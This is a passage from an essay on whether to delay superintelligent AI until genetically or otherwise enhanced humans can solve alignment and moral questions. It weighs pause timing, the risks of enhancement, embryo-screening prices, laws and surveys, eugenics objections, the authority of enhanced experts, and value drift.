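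Bostrom would often include a pause just before AI is deployed. According to Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development*, the pause would use the period when safety research advances fastest, and it might last weeks or months. That is too short a time to raise an enhanced child.

Bostrom counts only people who already exist. In the online discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, he says he wouldn't argue that this view is correct, only that its implications are worth working out. Critics there object that people now alive also care about humanity's future after their own deaths, and that Bostrom leaves out fates worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI. Olle Häggström, who is 58 and so would personally lose a lot from a long delay, also rejects the case for rushing, and in *Full speed ahead* he calls such acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

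If future generations count as much as people now alive, a better chance of survival is well worth a forty-year delay, since Ord calculated that humanity could wait far longer without losing much of its future. If only existing people count, the same delay could be a disaster. Choosing how long to pause therefore requires a view on how much unborn people matter, which is one of the questions the pause was supposed to leave open.

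However, Bostrom says in the same discussion that progress in longevity medicine would make a longer wait better for existing people. Biologists working on enhancement might contribute to such progress, and less advanced AI might help too. But Bostrom also warns that something unrelated to AI could cause civilisation to collapse during the wait.

### The reversal test

Even if governments managed a long pause, enhanced people might use their abilities to build dangerous AI. Benson-Tilsen's quickest argument against this worry is the reversal test, which Bostrom and Ord proposed in 2006. Under this test, people who oppose raising a trait consider whether they would like to lower it instead. If they oppose both, they should explain why today's level is best.

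Benson-Tilsen, writing as tsvibt, applies the test to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or some equally permanent disaster. He says that making people less intelligent wouldn't make humanity safer, and that it would be surprising if the present level were exactly right. He concludes that more intelligence would probably make humanity safer, though he adds that this isn't really a proof.

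His first step is open to doubt. If everyone's IQ fell by 15 points, there would be about a hundredth as many people above 160, and AGI might be generations away. People would also be worse at preventing wars and pandemics, but someone who thinks AI is by far the largest danger can't be sure that world would be less safe overall. One participant in the discussion of *HIA and X-risk part 2* argues that humans are barely intelligent enough to have technology, so another 20 or 30 IQ points could help a lot with alignment. If that is right, losing 20 or 30 points might have kept us from inventing AI.

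Benson-Tilsen himself suggests that today's level of cognitive ability could be special because society has partly adapted to it. Tax inspectors, for example, are used to tax evaders of roughly their own ability. If the evaders suddenly became much cleverer, they might escape control even if the inspectors also improved a little. This gives opponents of enhancement a reason to prefer the present level without assuming that it happens to be the best one by coincidence.

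The test also doesn't account for the transition. A world of highly intelligent people might be safer once its institutions had adjusted to them, but more dangerous for the first thirty years. If AGI arrived during that time, people might never reach the safer world.

### How enhancement could increase the danger

In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen looks for the best arguments against his own programme. He doesn't believe all of them, but some worry him. He assumes that AGI will kill everyone if it is built before alignment is solved, so he considers anything that brings AGI closer harmful unless it does even more to help with safety.

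Many gifted people enjoy ambitious technical puzzles, and AI companies offer them money and status. Enhanced children would hear warnings about AI as they grew up, but many people who now work on AI have heard such warnings too. Benson-Tilsen expects enhancement to speed up Blue research in particular, because that work depends most on difficult new ideas.

Alignment research needs difficult ideas too, but Benson-Tilsen gives reasons to think it would benefit less from enhancement than AI development would. AI developers can run many experiments at once and quickly see what works, while the worst alignment failures may appear only in machines that don't exist yet. One person's new training method may also improve dozens of existing systems. In alignment, much of the progress consists of learning why a promising approach can't work, and newcomers must absorb a lot of this before they can contribute.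 Alignment also depends more on patience and humility, which are less closely related to IQ.

Enhancement wouldn't be enough if it sped up AI development and alignment research equally. Suppose that at today's pace AGI needs 20 more years of work and alignment needs 40 (invented figures). If enhanced people doubled the speed of both, AGI would arrive in 10 years and a solution to alignment in 20, which is still too late. They would have to speed up alignment research at least twice as much as AI development to solve alignment in time.

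A small amount of enhancement may therefore be worse than a large amount. Someone who gains 10 IQ points could become a better AI engineer but still be unable to solve an alignment problem that the best living researchers can't solve. Clinics already sell embryo selection that offers gains of about this size or less, while strong methods don't exist. The harmful effect could come first, although it would start out tiny because so few couples use these services.

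Officials and voters might not keep up, because they need time to understand the danger and agree on laws, and most of those who will do this over the next few decades are already alive and won't be enhanced. Early users of enhancement may also be unusually willing to break rules, since they would have ignored the reasons for caution. Countries that allowed enhancement against international pressure might be equally ready to defy a ban on AGI.

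Some harm could begin before any enhanced person starts work. AI companies might hurry because they feared enhanced rivals would replace or stop them, and a government might rush to build AGI if it thought another country was producing geniuses. A bitter public argument over genetic enhancement could also distract politicians from AI. If Lifland and colleagues' forecast is right, only early reactions like these would matter, because AI would overtake human researchers before the first strongly enhanced children were born. Benson-Tilsen hopes the prospect of enhancement might also weaken the motive for building AGI, but he admits this effect is presumably not very large.

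### Whether extra ability would favour safety

Benson-Tilsen is optimistic mainly because he thinks doing good usually takes more understanding than doing harm. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do next. People building superintelligence would also have to get it right without trial and error. He therefore expects extra intelligence to help safety more than it helps recklessness.

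This argument and his worry about alignment both start from the lack of useful experiments. He argues that researchers who can't experiment need more intelligence, but he also worries that the lack of experiments stops them from making good use of the intelligence they have. Both could be true, because a problem can require great ability and still give able people few ways to make progress. Enhancement would then help only if the enhanced researchers could recognise their own mistakes before events revealed them. The evidence on philosophers and on myside bias gives little reason to expect that intelligence alone would let them do this.

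He also suggests that smarter heads of AI companies would be more likely to understand the danger and stop. People can fool themselves about distant, abstract risks, but they rarely do so about obvious ones, such as jumping off a roof. Greater understanding might make the danger from AI feel just as real.

One participant in the discussion is unconvinced, noting that almost none of the millions of people with IQs above 145 are trying to reduce the risk from AI, and concludes that intelligence has surprisingly little to do with knowing which problems matter most. This conclusion is too strong, because many of these people may never have looked closely at the arguments, and most work on something else for ordinary reasons. The people building advanced AI are better evidence, because many of them are highly able and know the warnings well but continue anyway.

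If a pause stopped AI development completely, enhanced people could work on alignment before AGI arrived. But Benson-Tilsen expects enhancement to help Blue research most, and he thinks a ban is least likely to stop that kind. Each new group of enhanced adults would include more people who could find a way to build AGI on ordinary computers. He hopes others in these groups would find better ways to enforce the ban.

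## Who would be enhanced and who would decide

Who is enhanced would partly determine whether enhanced people break a ban on AGI or help enforce it. A foundation could choose a few dozen people and enhance only them. Companies could sell enhancement to anyone who can afford it. Or governments could offer it to everyone, as many do with vaccines.

Benson-Tilsen favours wide access to enhancement. He thinks most people don't want anyone to build AGI, but a few try anyway. Society, in his view, normally restrains such people through pressure from a strong moral majority. Writing as tsvibt, he argues that a technology that makes its users more powerful can upset this balance if only a few people have it. People who already ignore the majority's rules might get it, or its users might start ignoring the rules. If nearly everyone has it, the majority gets better at restraining the rest, and perhaps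 also at working out what is right.

Yudkowsky and Soares have a small team in mind. On the If Anyone Builds It website, they say they expect the team's problems to be manageable if its members are visibly altruistic from the start, become more intelligent slowly, and work in a well-designed institution with good incentives.

### A chosen team

If a team is to be enhanced, the first people to hold power are those who choose its members. Suppose a selection committee has one place left and two volunteers, one who gave a kidney to a stranger and one who gave up a career to look after a disabled brother. Both are visibly altruistic, but a committee that prefers the kidney donor is putting impartial kindness above loyalty to family, and philosophers still disagree about whether that is right. The committee's answer to one of the questions the team was formed to study would then be built into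 its membership before it started work.

These conditions also suit adults better than embryos. An adult volunteer has a record of how they treat people, and doctors could raise their ability in small steps and stop if the volunteer began to behave worse. An embryo has no such record, and each small genetic step takes a generation. The conditions therefore fit poorly with the genetic route, which Benson-Tilsen trusts most.

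The institution would be hard to design because its supervisors would be less able than the people they supervised. Ambitious people would also have a strong reason to seem altruistic if admission depended on it. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that ordinary conflicts of interest matter far more in a group that will create superintelligence.

In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen calls restricted access largely infeasible and ethically fraught. He doesn't think the inventors of a method must share it with everyone at once, but he expects that withholding it would cause a lot of justified conflict. Clinics already use embryo screening to reduce the risk of disease, so he thinks society has a strong interest in equal access. But he expects equal access only in the medium term, after the expensive early stages.

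### Buyers

Companies already sell those early stages. In the United States, one cycle of IVF starts at about $15,000, according to D'Agostino (2026), in *Optimized Offspring*. Orchid, a screening company, charges another $2,500 per embryo. Nucleus sells IVF and screening together for about $40,000, and its sample report shows a child with a predicted IQ of "+2 points". NPR's *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (2026) gives prices of up to $50,000, excluding IVF. Medicaid, the public insurance for low-income Americans, doesn't pay for IVF (Live Science, 2026). By May 2026 the companies had scored thousands of embryos for hundreds of prospective parents.

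A market gives the children of wealthy people an advantage, but who buys doesn't depend only on money. In *Public views on polygenic screening of embryos*, Meyer, Tan and colleagues (2023) asked Americans how likely they would be to choose embryos for educational success if the service were free. University graduates put the likelihood at 48% on average, and everyone else at 40%. Meyer and colleagues warn that the gains could build up over several generations in the same families.

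Some people would refuse enhancement at any price. In *Human cognitive enhancement and reprogenetic technologies in Malaysia*, a survey of Muslim undergraduates, about 55% rejected polygenic embryo screening and 21% accepted it. Children often share their parents' beliefs. If the children of people who bought screening later worked out what everyone should value, few of them would have grown up in devout families. Free screening would only partly correct this, because people who object to it would still refuse.

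Investors gain power too. D'Agostino reports that OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman was an early investor in the screening company Genomic Prediction and has backed the embryo-editing company Preventive. Altman has a stake in the technology that Yudkowsky and Soares, who want to shut OpenAI down, would like to use afterwards.

### The first decades

Whatever people intend, few will have access to strong enhancement at first. IVF spread slowly. The first IVF baby was born in 1978, and 45 years later IVF accounted for only 2.6% of American births, according to Undark. Strong enhancement might spread faster, since it would give fertile couples a reason to use IVF. But paying Nucleus's price for the roughly 3.7 million American births each year would cost about $150 billion, and today's screening adds only a few IQ points.

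Even a small enhanced group could make up most of the people with very high IQs. Suppose 100,000 American children had IQs averaging 3.3 SDs above the mean, as in Benson-Tilsen's calculation, and varied as much as other people do. About 24,000 of them would have IQs above 160, compared with about 11,000 people in the rest of the country. Roughly one American in 3,400 would be enhanced, but the group would include more than two thirds of Americans with IQs above 160.

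Cheaper treatment would take a generation to change this. If most families could afford it 15 years after the first enhanced births, the first group would still be the only enhanced adults for about 15 years. By Benson-Tilsen's reasoning, enhancement could free a minority from the majority's control during those years. His claim about wide access describes a later society, and somebody may have to decide what to build before that society exists.

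The early choice is between a small group chosen by a committee and a small group that can pay. The committee's team would be easier to supervise, but it would concentrate great ability in one place. Children whose parents paid would be spread across thousands of families with different aims, so they would be less likely to seize power together, but nobody would be responsible for stopping them from joining an AI company. A lottery for publicly funded places would not admit more people, but it would make the first group more representative of the applicants.

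Public funding could come with conditions. One commenter on *New cause area* imagines a charity that offers free enhancement to people who also accept a moral or character "upgrade", and admits that it is hard to say who should define moral improvement. Under such a scheme, parents who couldn't afford to buy intelligence alone would have to accept somebody else's idea of a good character to get it.

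### What the law allows

American companies can legally sell embryo scores for intelligence. Furrer, Barlevy and colleagues (2024), in *Public Attitudes, Interests, and Concerns Regarding Polygenic Embryo Screening*, note that nobody regulates which polygenic traits these companies may screen for. Britain lets clinics test embryos only for serious conditions. Singapore doesn't permit polygenic screening, according to *Singaporean attitudes to cognitive enhancement*, which also cites evidence that people in China have used it.

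The law is much stricter on editing. Meyer and colleagues put the number of countries that don't permit heritable editing at about 70. British law forbids clinics from implanting an embryo with edited DNA, EU rules forbid clinical trials of gene therapies that change the germline, and China made implanting an edited embryo a crime after He Jiankui's experiment. Japan's parliament passed a law in July 2026 to prevent the birth of gene-edited "designer babies" (Tuoi Tre News, *Japan enacts bill to regulate gene-edited 'designer babies'*, 2026).

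The American ban is less secure because it lapses unless Congress renews it each year. Since 2015, Congress has used a clause in its yearly spending laws to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Stein (2026) reports in *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* that Origin Genomics hopes to show that the benefits of editing out diseases outweigh the risks. Companies might also go to countries with looser laws, according to Undark.

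Many scientists want to delay heritable genome editing. On 27 May 2025, three organisations representing researchers and companies in cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year worldwide moratorium, because they considered such editing too risky and ethically fraught for clinical use (Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium*, 2025). BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline* notes that the statement has no legal force, but the organisations hope it will guide legislators. They repeated the call that November in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025), after news reports about companies trying to make such editing seem normal.

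In *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, Smith and Hunt (2026) defend the moratorium partly by arguing that there is little medical need for embryo editing. Undark cites an analysis of 19 single-gene disorders, which found that fewer than a dozen American births a year could benefit, those in which the parents would otherwise pass the disorder to every embryo. With so few patients to point to, supporters of enhancement would have to persuade legislators that it is worth allowing for its own sake.

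A moratorium until 2035 would delay the fastest version of the genetic route by only about three years if laboratory research continued. It also might not cover repeated rounds of embryo selection, which don't require editing.

### What people say they want

Meyer and colleagues surveyed 6,823 Americans in January 2022, asking them to imagine that they were already using IVF and that a free, safe service would raise their child's chance of attending a top-100 college from 3% to 5%. On average, respondents said they were 43% likely to use embryo screening for this, 34% likely to use gene editing and 69% likely to use an SAT prep course. Those who read that nine in ten others used embryo screening gave answers about 5 percentage points higher than those who read that one in ten did.

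Two newer sources suggest different conclusions. The University of Oxford's *People say they would not want to test embryos for traits* describes an August 2026 study by Edmond Awad and colleagues. The Ethics and Public Policy Center, an American think tank that suggests banning or limiting tests for traits such as intelligence, published its own poll in *Embryo Genetic Screening Polling and Policies* (2025).

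| Survey | Americans asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Meyer and colleagues | 6,823 | 58% had no moral objection to polygenic screening, and 41% had none to gene editing |
| Furrer and colleagues | About 1,430 | 72% approved of polygenic screening, but 37% approved of it for intelligence |
| EPPC | 1,100 | Four in five had at least some concerns about embryo screening |
| University of Oxford | 735 | 65% would test their embryos for low IQ |

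The results are less contradictory than they look. Someone can approve of a technology and still worry about it, and Furrer and colleagues found that both attitudes were common. Awad's team asked about avoiding low IQ, while earlier researchers asked about choosing high IQ, which seems to appeal to fewer people.

Awad's team also gave 732 other Americans pairs of imaginary embryos to choose between. They were 32 percentage points less likely to pick an embryo if it had a raised chance of low IQ, and 40 points less likely if it had a raised chance of heart disease. People in China answered similarly. So parents who feel uneasy about asking for an IQ score may still act on one if a clinic supplies it.

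People who say yes in a survey don't have to pay for it, however. In Furrer and colleagues' survey, those interested in screening would pay a median of $1,000, a small fraction of the present price. *What do people think about genetic engineering?*, a review of surveys from many countries, found none where the public approved of genetically enhancing unborn babies. Opinion can change quickly, though. Meyer and colleagues note that most Americans objected to IVF in 1969, but more than 60% supported it in 1978, a month after the first IVF birth.

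All these questions were about people's own children or about medicine in general. A parent who would happily accept a slightly cleverer child might still object to producing people far cleverer than anyone alive and expecting everyone else to trust their views on ethics.

### What the children could object to

No child consents to a genome, edited or not, and parents routinely make medical decisions for their children. But participants in a roundtable discussion published by ISCT (2025), one of the bodies behind the moratorium, raised the problem that parents can consent to heritable editing for an embryo but not for the later generations who will inherit the change.

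According to *Reversible Germline Editing Framework Challenges Traditional Ethical Barriers in Human Genetics* (2026), the bioethicists Peter Sykora and Arthur Caplan argue that new molecular methods for reversing edits weaken the case for prohibition. Such methods could address much of the worry about descendants, who might remove a change they didn't want. The methods would help the first edited child less, because reversing an edit in adulthood wouldn't undo its effect on how the brain grew.

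The children might also object that somebody made them for a job. James Tabery, a bioethicist at the University of Utah, told NPR that parents who pay for a clever child may blame the child for doing badly at school. A child created for the postponement strategy could face the far heavier expectation of helping to save humanity. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas argued in *The Future of Human Nature* (2003) that people who know that someone else designed them may find it hard to see themselves as shaping their own lives.

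*The principle of genomic liberty*, an essay from the Berkeley Genomics Project, which Benson-Tilsen co-founded, defends such choices under the name "altruistic liberty". This would give parents a strong right to make well-informed choices that a reasonable person would agree are aimed at giving a child a life that benefits others. How the adults behave after the birth probably matters more than why they wanted the child. Parents have long had children for mixed reasons, including help on the farm and company in old age, and plenty of those children were loved and left free to go their own way.

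A related objection comes from the American philosopher Joel Feinberg, who argued in 1980 that children have a right to an open future, meaning that adults shouldn't close off important choices before the child is old enough to make them. Greater intelligence seems easily compatible with this right, since a brilliant child can still become a gardener, but an upbringing devoted to AI alignment might violate it.

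Respecting this right would make the programme larger. Suppose it needs 300 researchers. If its directors trained the children for the work from an early age and half took it up, 600 children would be enough. If the directors left the children alone and 3% chose the work, they would need 10,000 (both percentages are invented). A larger programme would also give the children more peers. tsvibt suspects that very clever children who lack friends of similar ability are drawn to ambitious projects they can do alone, such as building AI, and would be more inclined to work with others if they had many peers. He calls this speculative.

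### The charge of eugenics

Eugenics is the attempt to improve a population's inherited traits. In the twentieth century it led American states to sterilise more than 60,000 people, many by force. It also led Nazi Germany to sterilise about 400,000 people before the regime began murdering disabled people. *There is a word for this, and that word is 'eugenics'* (Ball, 2026) applies the term to a company that lets parents choose among their embryos.

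Defenders reply that parents, not states, would make the choices. Glenn Cohen, a bioethicist at Harvard Law School, says in Genetic Literacy Project's *The future creeps closer* (2024) that the historic evil of eugenics was that it was "forced on people". *The principle of genomic liberty* turns this reply into a political rule that gives parents the right to choose their children's genomes freely. Under the same rule, no government could require parents to use the technology.

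The essay allows governments to ban some choices, including changes that are clearly very unsafe, that remove a core part of human nature such as conscience, or that make a child too obedient to say what it thinks. It also relies on children growing up and telling others whether their parents chose well, but this safeguard is slow. If clinics produced enhanced children every year, nearly twenty younger groups would be born before anyone in the first was old enough to give a considered opinion as an adult.

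The proposal for genomic liberty includes, among its examples of unsafe changes, traits far outside the human range, such as a height of ten feet. Intelligence seven standard deviations above the mean would probably be outside that range too, so a government could accept genomic liberty and still forbid Benson-Tilsen's target until there was good evidence that it was safe.

Critics doubt that parents' private choices affect only their own families. Fechtel (2026), in *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?*, accuses screening companies of pressing parents to help their children compete from the first moments of life. Meyer and colleagues' college example shows how such pressure could arise. If every family used the service, the top 100 colleges would still have places for only 3% of students, and parents would have paid just to keep up. Meyer and colleagues add that someone may want a more equal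 society and still buy an advantage for their own child. They also ask how people with traits that others select against can remain fully welcome.

The appeal to parental choice is a good reason not to equate a couple in a fertility clinic with forced sterilisation, but it is a weaker defence of a foundation that recruits parents to produce geniuses. Even if everyone volunteers, the foundation has a plan for which kinds of people should exist and what they are for. Supporters of eugenics also ranked people by worth, which was wrong even without force. A programme's directors could avoid such a ranking by insisting that their graduates are better at certain problems but count for no more than anyone else. That would be harder to maintain if the directors also wanted the graduates to decide what everyone should value.

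### Whether anyone has to accept the answers

Enhanced philosophers might conclude that a future AI should give a fish's pain the same weight as a human's, based on a 4,000-page argument that no unenhanced person can follow. Fishing communities could then ask why they should give up their living because of that argument.

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the political philosopher David Estlund accepts that some people know better than others what a society should do, but denies that this gives them a right to rule. A doctor may know that you should stop smoking and still have no authority to order you to. Estlund calls the step from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy. He thinks political authority needs a justification that all reasonable points of view can accept, and people can reasonably disagree about who the moral experts are. He also warns that a well-educated group may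 share biases that cancel out the benefit of its education. Enhanced people from similar families might likewise share biases that cancel out the benefit of their enhancement.

People sometimes obey experts whose reasoning they can't follow. Airline passengers can't judge how a pilot lands in fog, but they do what the crew tells them, with good reason. They can see that planes nearly always land safely, and the pilots are licensed by governments they can vote out. Nothing comparable would show people that a theory of value was correct.

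The enhanced philosophers' authority would differ from that of parents, to whom a supporter might compare them. Parents rightly decide for small children, but only until the children grow up, whereas unenhanced adults would never outgrow the philosophers' authority. Adult enhancement would ease this problem if it were widely available, since a sceptic could take the treatment and then read the 4,000 pages. Genetic enhancement would not let sceptics check the pages themselves, and at best their grandchildren could do so.

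Without authority, the enhanced would have to earn trust, and agreement between independent groups might help. Suppose a question has five possible answers, and each group has a 60% chance of finding the right one and a 10% chance of settling on each wrong one. If two groups agree, there is a 90% chance that they are right. But if there is also a 20% chance that both groups share a blind spot that leads them to the same wrong answer, they are right only 55% of the time when they agree. Adding a third group that would share any such blind spot wouldn't help. When all three agreed, they would be right only 46% of the time, because their agreement would be stronger evidence of the blind spot.

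So the groups would have to be really different from one another. They could come from different countries and religions, have parents who selected for different traits, and publish their conclusions before reading one another's. This would be hard with only a few hundred enhanced people to divide among them, which is another argument for wider access.

Enhanced people could also earn some trust through a track record on questions that others can check, especially questions close to ethics. They could predict which of several policies a thousand citizens would support after a month of hearings, or design a rule for allocating donated kidneys and see whether doctors and patients still thought it fair five years later. Success would show that they understood what other people care about, but not that they were right when they thought everyone else was mistaken, which is when they would most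 need people's trust.

The remaining check is a veto: elected governments could treat the enhanced philosophers' conclusions as advice and hold a vote before anyone built those conclusions into an AI. This respects Estlund's point, because the authority would come from the vote. Voters couldn't judge the full argument, but they could hear a rival enhanced group argue against it. They would still be open to manipulation by people far more persuasive than any living politician. The vote would need a simple majority, since a rule that let any small group block proposals could produce the endless delay that Hanson feared.

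Voters lose little by rejecting the enhanced philosophers' answer while a pause on AI development holds, because the question stays open. But if the pause is about to collapse, rejecting the answer may leave them with an AI whose values came from whichever company finished first.

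## Whether enhanced people would keep our values

Suppose enhanced philosophers spend ten years studying the moral status of minds and conclude that the welfare of ordinary humans counts for little. They believe a being matters in proportion to how much it can understand and experience, and they give our welfare about as much weight as we give a hen's. They have checked every step of the argument and bear us no ill will.

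Supporters of postponement can't reject this conclusion just because it is new. They wanted to wait for better philosophers who might discover something we had missed, and there would be little point in waiting if those philosophers only repeated today's opinions. But hardly anyone would want to build an AI on this theory, so supporters need some way to tell a correction from value drift.

### Correction and drift

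Value drift is defined too broadly if it includes every change that people's earlier selves would not accept as a correction. A slave owner in 1750 would not have accepted abolition as a correction. In Gallup polls, 4% of Americans approved of marriage between black and white people in 1958, and 94% did in 2021. Most people now call that change moral progress, though many of those who disapproved in 1958 never changed their minds.

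How a change happens is a better guide. A philosopher who stops eating crab after learning that crabs feel pain has applied a concern she already had to a new fact. If she stopped caring about crabs because a brain treatment removed her capacity for pity, she would have learned nothing. Enhanced philosophers could come to believe the hen theory either way, and they might give the same long argument for it in both cases.

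In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers judging persuasion illegitimate if the same process could have convinced someone of anything. He finds this test too narrow, because some messages might corrupt people through their content. Harmless attachments can also fail it, since a child grows fond of whichever town it lives in. He imagines an altruist who learns that reading a certain novel would turn them into an egoist, even though the novel contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. The altruist would call this change brainwashing before reading the novel but insight afterwards.

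Some apparent value drift might be harmless. In a talk at the Foresight Institute's *Value Drift & Paretotropism* session, Hanson observes that people often use "values" to mean something more changeable than the fixed goals of decision theory, such as the positions of their faction. An enhanced philosopher could abandon a party's positions without caring less about anyone. The hen theory is different because it changes whose welfare counts.

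Even if enhanced people kept all our values, that would not clearly be a success. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad warn that aligning AI with human preferences could as easily cause a catastrophe as prevent one, given humanity's moral record. Suppose natural selection made people suspicious of strangers because this helped their ancestors survive. Enhanced philosophers might reasonably discount the suspicion once they knew where it came from. But they could discount our special concern for our own species for the same reason, so they couldn't decide whether to keep a value from its origin alone.

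### Whether a better-informed self speaks for us

Some philosophers think that what is good for a person depends on what a better-informed version of that person would advise. Peter Railton proposed in 1986 that your good is what you would want yourself to want if you were fully and vividly informed and made no mistakes in reasoning. The writer crazy88 uses an example to explain why this definition relies on the informed self's advice rather than on what the informed self would want for itself. Someone who wants to see a film should look up when it starts, but a fully informed version of them would not want to look it up, because they would already know.

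Michael Smith, an Australian philosopher, used a similar idea in *The Moral Problem* (1994) to explain what we have reason to do, and expected fully rational people to agree in the end. If he is right, enhanced philosophers might be approaching conclusions that all of us would reach if we were fully rational. Railton's account of each person's own good doesn't require such agreement. His account of morality counts the interests of everyone affected equally, which rules out the hen theory, but only because the definition includes a moral assumption.

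In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that an AI act on what humanity would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had developed further together. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B, so in a clear sense he wants box B. Predicting what Fred would want after years of education and enhancement is much harder. Yudkowsky uses "distance" to mean how hard it would be to explain the predicted wish to the present Fred. At a short distance, Fred would agree as soon as he heard it; at a medium distance, he would need long argument and study; and at a long distance, he would find it incomprehensible.

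Railton's imaginary adviser wants things only on behalf of the less informed self, but enhanced philosophers would have lives and interests of their own, and they would benefit from a theory that ranked them above everyone else. Those who developed from selected embryos would also have no unenhanced earlier selves to speak for.

In 1994 the philosopher David Sobel pointed out that people's outlooks change over time, so each person has many possible better-informed selves, who may give conflicting advice. He also argued that people can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one life may spoil their judgement of another. A better-informed self might therefore have to live each life in turn, forget it, and recover all the memories at the end, which could leave that self confused or even insane.

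Sobel's last objection, the most relevant to the hen theory, is that an idealised self might conclude that its limited original would be better off dead, much as we might judge our own lives after severe brain damage. Enhanced philosophers could undervalue ordinary lives by comparing them with their own. Psychologists have found that people typically weigh a loss about twice as heavily as an equal gain. A philosopher who imagines falling back to an IQ of 100 may therefore exaggerate how bad that life is for someone who has never had any other.

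To deal with conflicting advice, crazy88 borrows Bostrom's idea of a parliament in which many versions of a person vote and trade. This also means that no single adviser has to live every life. But crazy88 concedes that it may not answer Sobel's last objection, and a parliament of only enhanced people could unanimously look down on everyone else. In *Against utilitarianism*, gwern replies that Sobel demands an adviser who never makes a mistake, and that much of his argument fails without this demand. That is a fair defence of the postponement strategy, which only needs better judgement than today's.

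The philosopher Connie Rosati objected in 1995 that a person's good must connect with something they care about. Reviewing her article, Norlin (1995) gives the example of someone who hurts friends by freely pointing out their faults. An adviser needs empathy to understand the harm, but if the person lacks empathy, they may not care what an empathetic adviser wants for them. Rosati also doubted that anyone could fully appreciate both a life of sympathy and a life of deliberate insensitivity and still have a settled character from which to choose between them. Norlin thinks she doesn't prove this impossible. He adds that her objections don't apply to a more modest standard, such as what people would want if they knew everything they were capable of knowing.

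Norlin's modest standard suits small enhancements. A woman who gains 15 IQ points and still enjoys her old friends can plausibly speak for the person she was. Someone 7 SDs above the mean might understand much more but would have a weaker claim to speak for what the rest of us want. The strategy depends on enhanced people being different enough from us to find new answers but similar enough that those answers still reflect our values.

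Moral realists, who believe in moral facts that don't depend on anyone's attitudes, can avoid this trade-off. The philosopher David Enoch, whom gwern quotes, compares idealising a person to charging a watch. We keep the battery full because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the correct time were by definition whatever the watch showed, we would have no such reason to charge it. If moral facts don't depend on us, better thinkers may track them better, and the hen theory could be true even if we would never accept it. But if values come from our own attitudes, it is unclear why cleverer people's attitudes should replace ours.

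Carlsmith explores the view that values come from our attitudes by imagining "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrors. He says they are a bit like happiness but probably not conscious, and that the rest is beyond Carlsmith's understanding. Carlsmith is tempted to prefer a world of happy puppies. He concludes that his possible selves have only as much authority as he chooses to give them. He also warns against relying on a changed person's approval of the change, because someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips could believe the brainwashing had shown them the truth. Enhanced people could likewise be sincere but wrong in saying that their values hadn't drifted.

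### Choosing to become someone else

An adult volunteer would face this difficulty before treatment. In *Transformative Experience*, the philosopher L. A. Paul imagines that you could become a vampire. Your vampire friends say it is fabulous, but also that nobody can understand it without becoming one. You can't work out in advance what the life would be like, and your friends' recommendation reflects the preferences they have as vampires. A volunteer who asked enhanced people whether they were glad they had the treatment would have the same problem.

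The philosopher Krister Bykvist describes a related puzzle in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*. If your preferences decide which life is better for you, and the choice changes your preferences, you have no stable standard for choosing. A volunteer might prefer ordinary life before enhancement and enhanced life afterwards, so the two preferences would support different decisions.

However, people can consider more than what a life would feel like. *Choosing to be changed* objects that Paul's approach leaves out moral reasons and a person's practical identity, meaning the commitments that make them who they are. A doctor could refuse a treatment likely to make her indifferent to her patients, even if she knew she would be content afterwards. Volunteers can reasonably decide this way, provided they know roughly how the treatment affects people's commitments.

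### How drift could happen

Genetic selection might change temperament by accident, because a laboratory can select only for traits that somebody has measured. In *Downside risks of genomic selection*, Benson-Tilsen (writing as tsvibt, 2022) warns that there may be no feasible way to score embryos for kindness or wisdom. If some variants raise intelligence but reduce kindness, repeated selection for intelligence would make people less kind without anyone noticing.

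The genetics of personality is also less advanced than the genetics of intelligence. A commenter on *Genetic enhancement as a cause area* says that large genetic studies of personality have largely failed. This makes it hard for clinics to protect kindness, and doesn't show that enhancing intelligence would leave it intact. More encouragingly, many different sets of variants could produce the same gain in intelligence. In the simple model with 10,000 variants, an average person lacks about 10,000 helpful copies, and adding about 700 of them would raise a genome 10 SDs above average. A laboratory could therefore leave out any variant it suspected of affecting temperament.

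Growing up among far less able people could also change what enhanced people care about. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, tsvibt suspects that some very clever children suffer from bullying and rigid schools. These children may also lose faith in society when they see adults break the rules they preach, and look for ways to overturn it on their own. He doesn't know how common this is, and says it could affect 4% or 40% of the clever people who end up trying to build AGI. His earlier essay raises the possibility that people are kind while they depend on one another and cruel when they don't. This would matter because enhanced people might need very little from the rest of us.

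Other people might shape enhanced children's values on purpose. tsvibt imagines governments selecting for obedience or a willingness to use violence, and parents selecting for ruthlessness to help their children compete. Bess's *Germline Engineering and Human Autonomy* summarises Habermas's fear that such choices would impose another person's preferences on the child's deepest identity. But genetic control would be imprecise. If a clinic raised average obedience by 2 SDs, about 1 child in 44 would still be no more obedient than today's average person. An employer could also change an enhanced group without altering anyone's genes, by promoting researchers whose conclusions pleased its donors.

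Benson-Tilsen says in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* that uploading carries the greatest risk of value drift. Engineers would copy as much of a brain as they could and fill in the missing details by trial and error. Suppose an uploaded philosopher solves the same 90 out of 100 puzzles under either of two settings for a simulated brain chemical, but under one of them she no longer loves her daughter. Engineers who tested only her reasoning would have no reason to reject that setting. They might then use it in many fast-running copies of her, and the copies could soon persuade one another that attachments to particular people are irrational.

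### Intelligence and values in living people

Among living people, intelligence is only weakly related to most measures of character. *Personality and Intelligence* (Anglim, Dunlop and colleagues, 2022) combined data on 162,636 people. Of the five main personality traits, intelligence correlated most strongly with openness to new ideas and experiences (0.20) and neuroticism, the tendency to feel anxious or upset (−0.09). Its correlation with agreeableness, which includes compassion, was weaker still.

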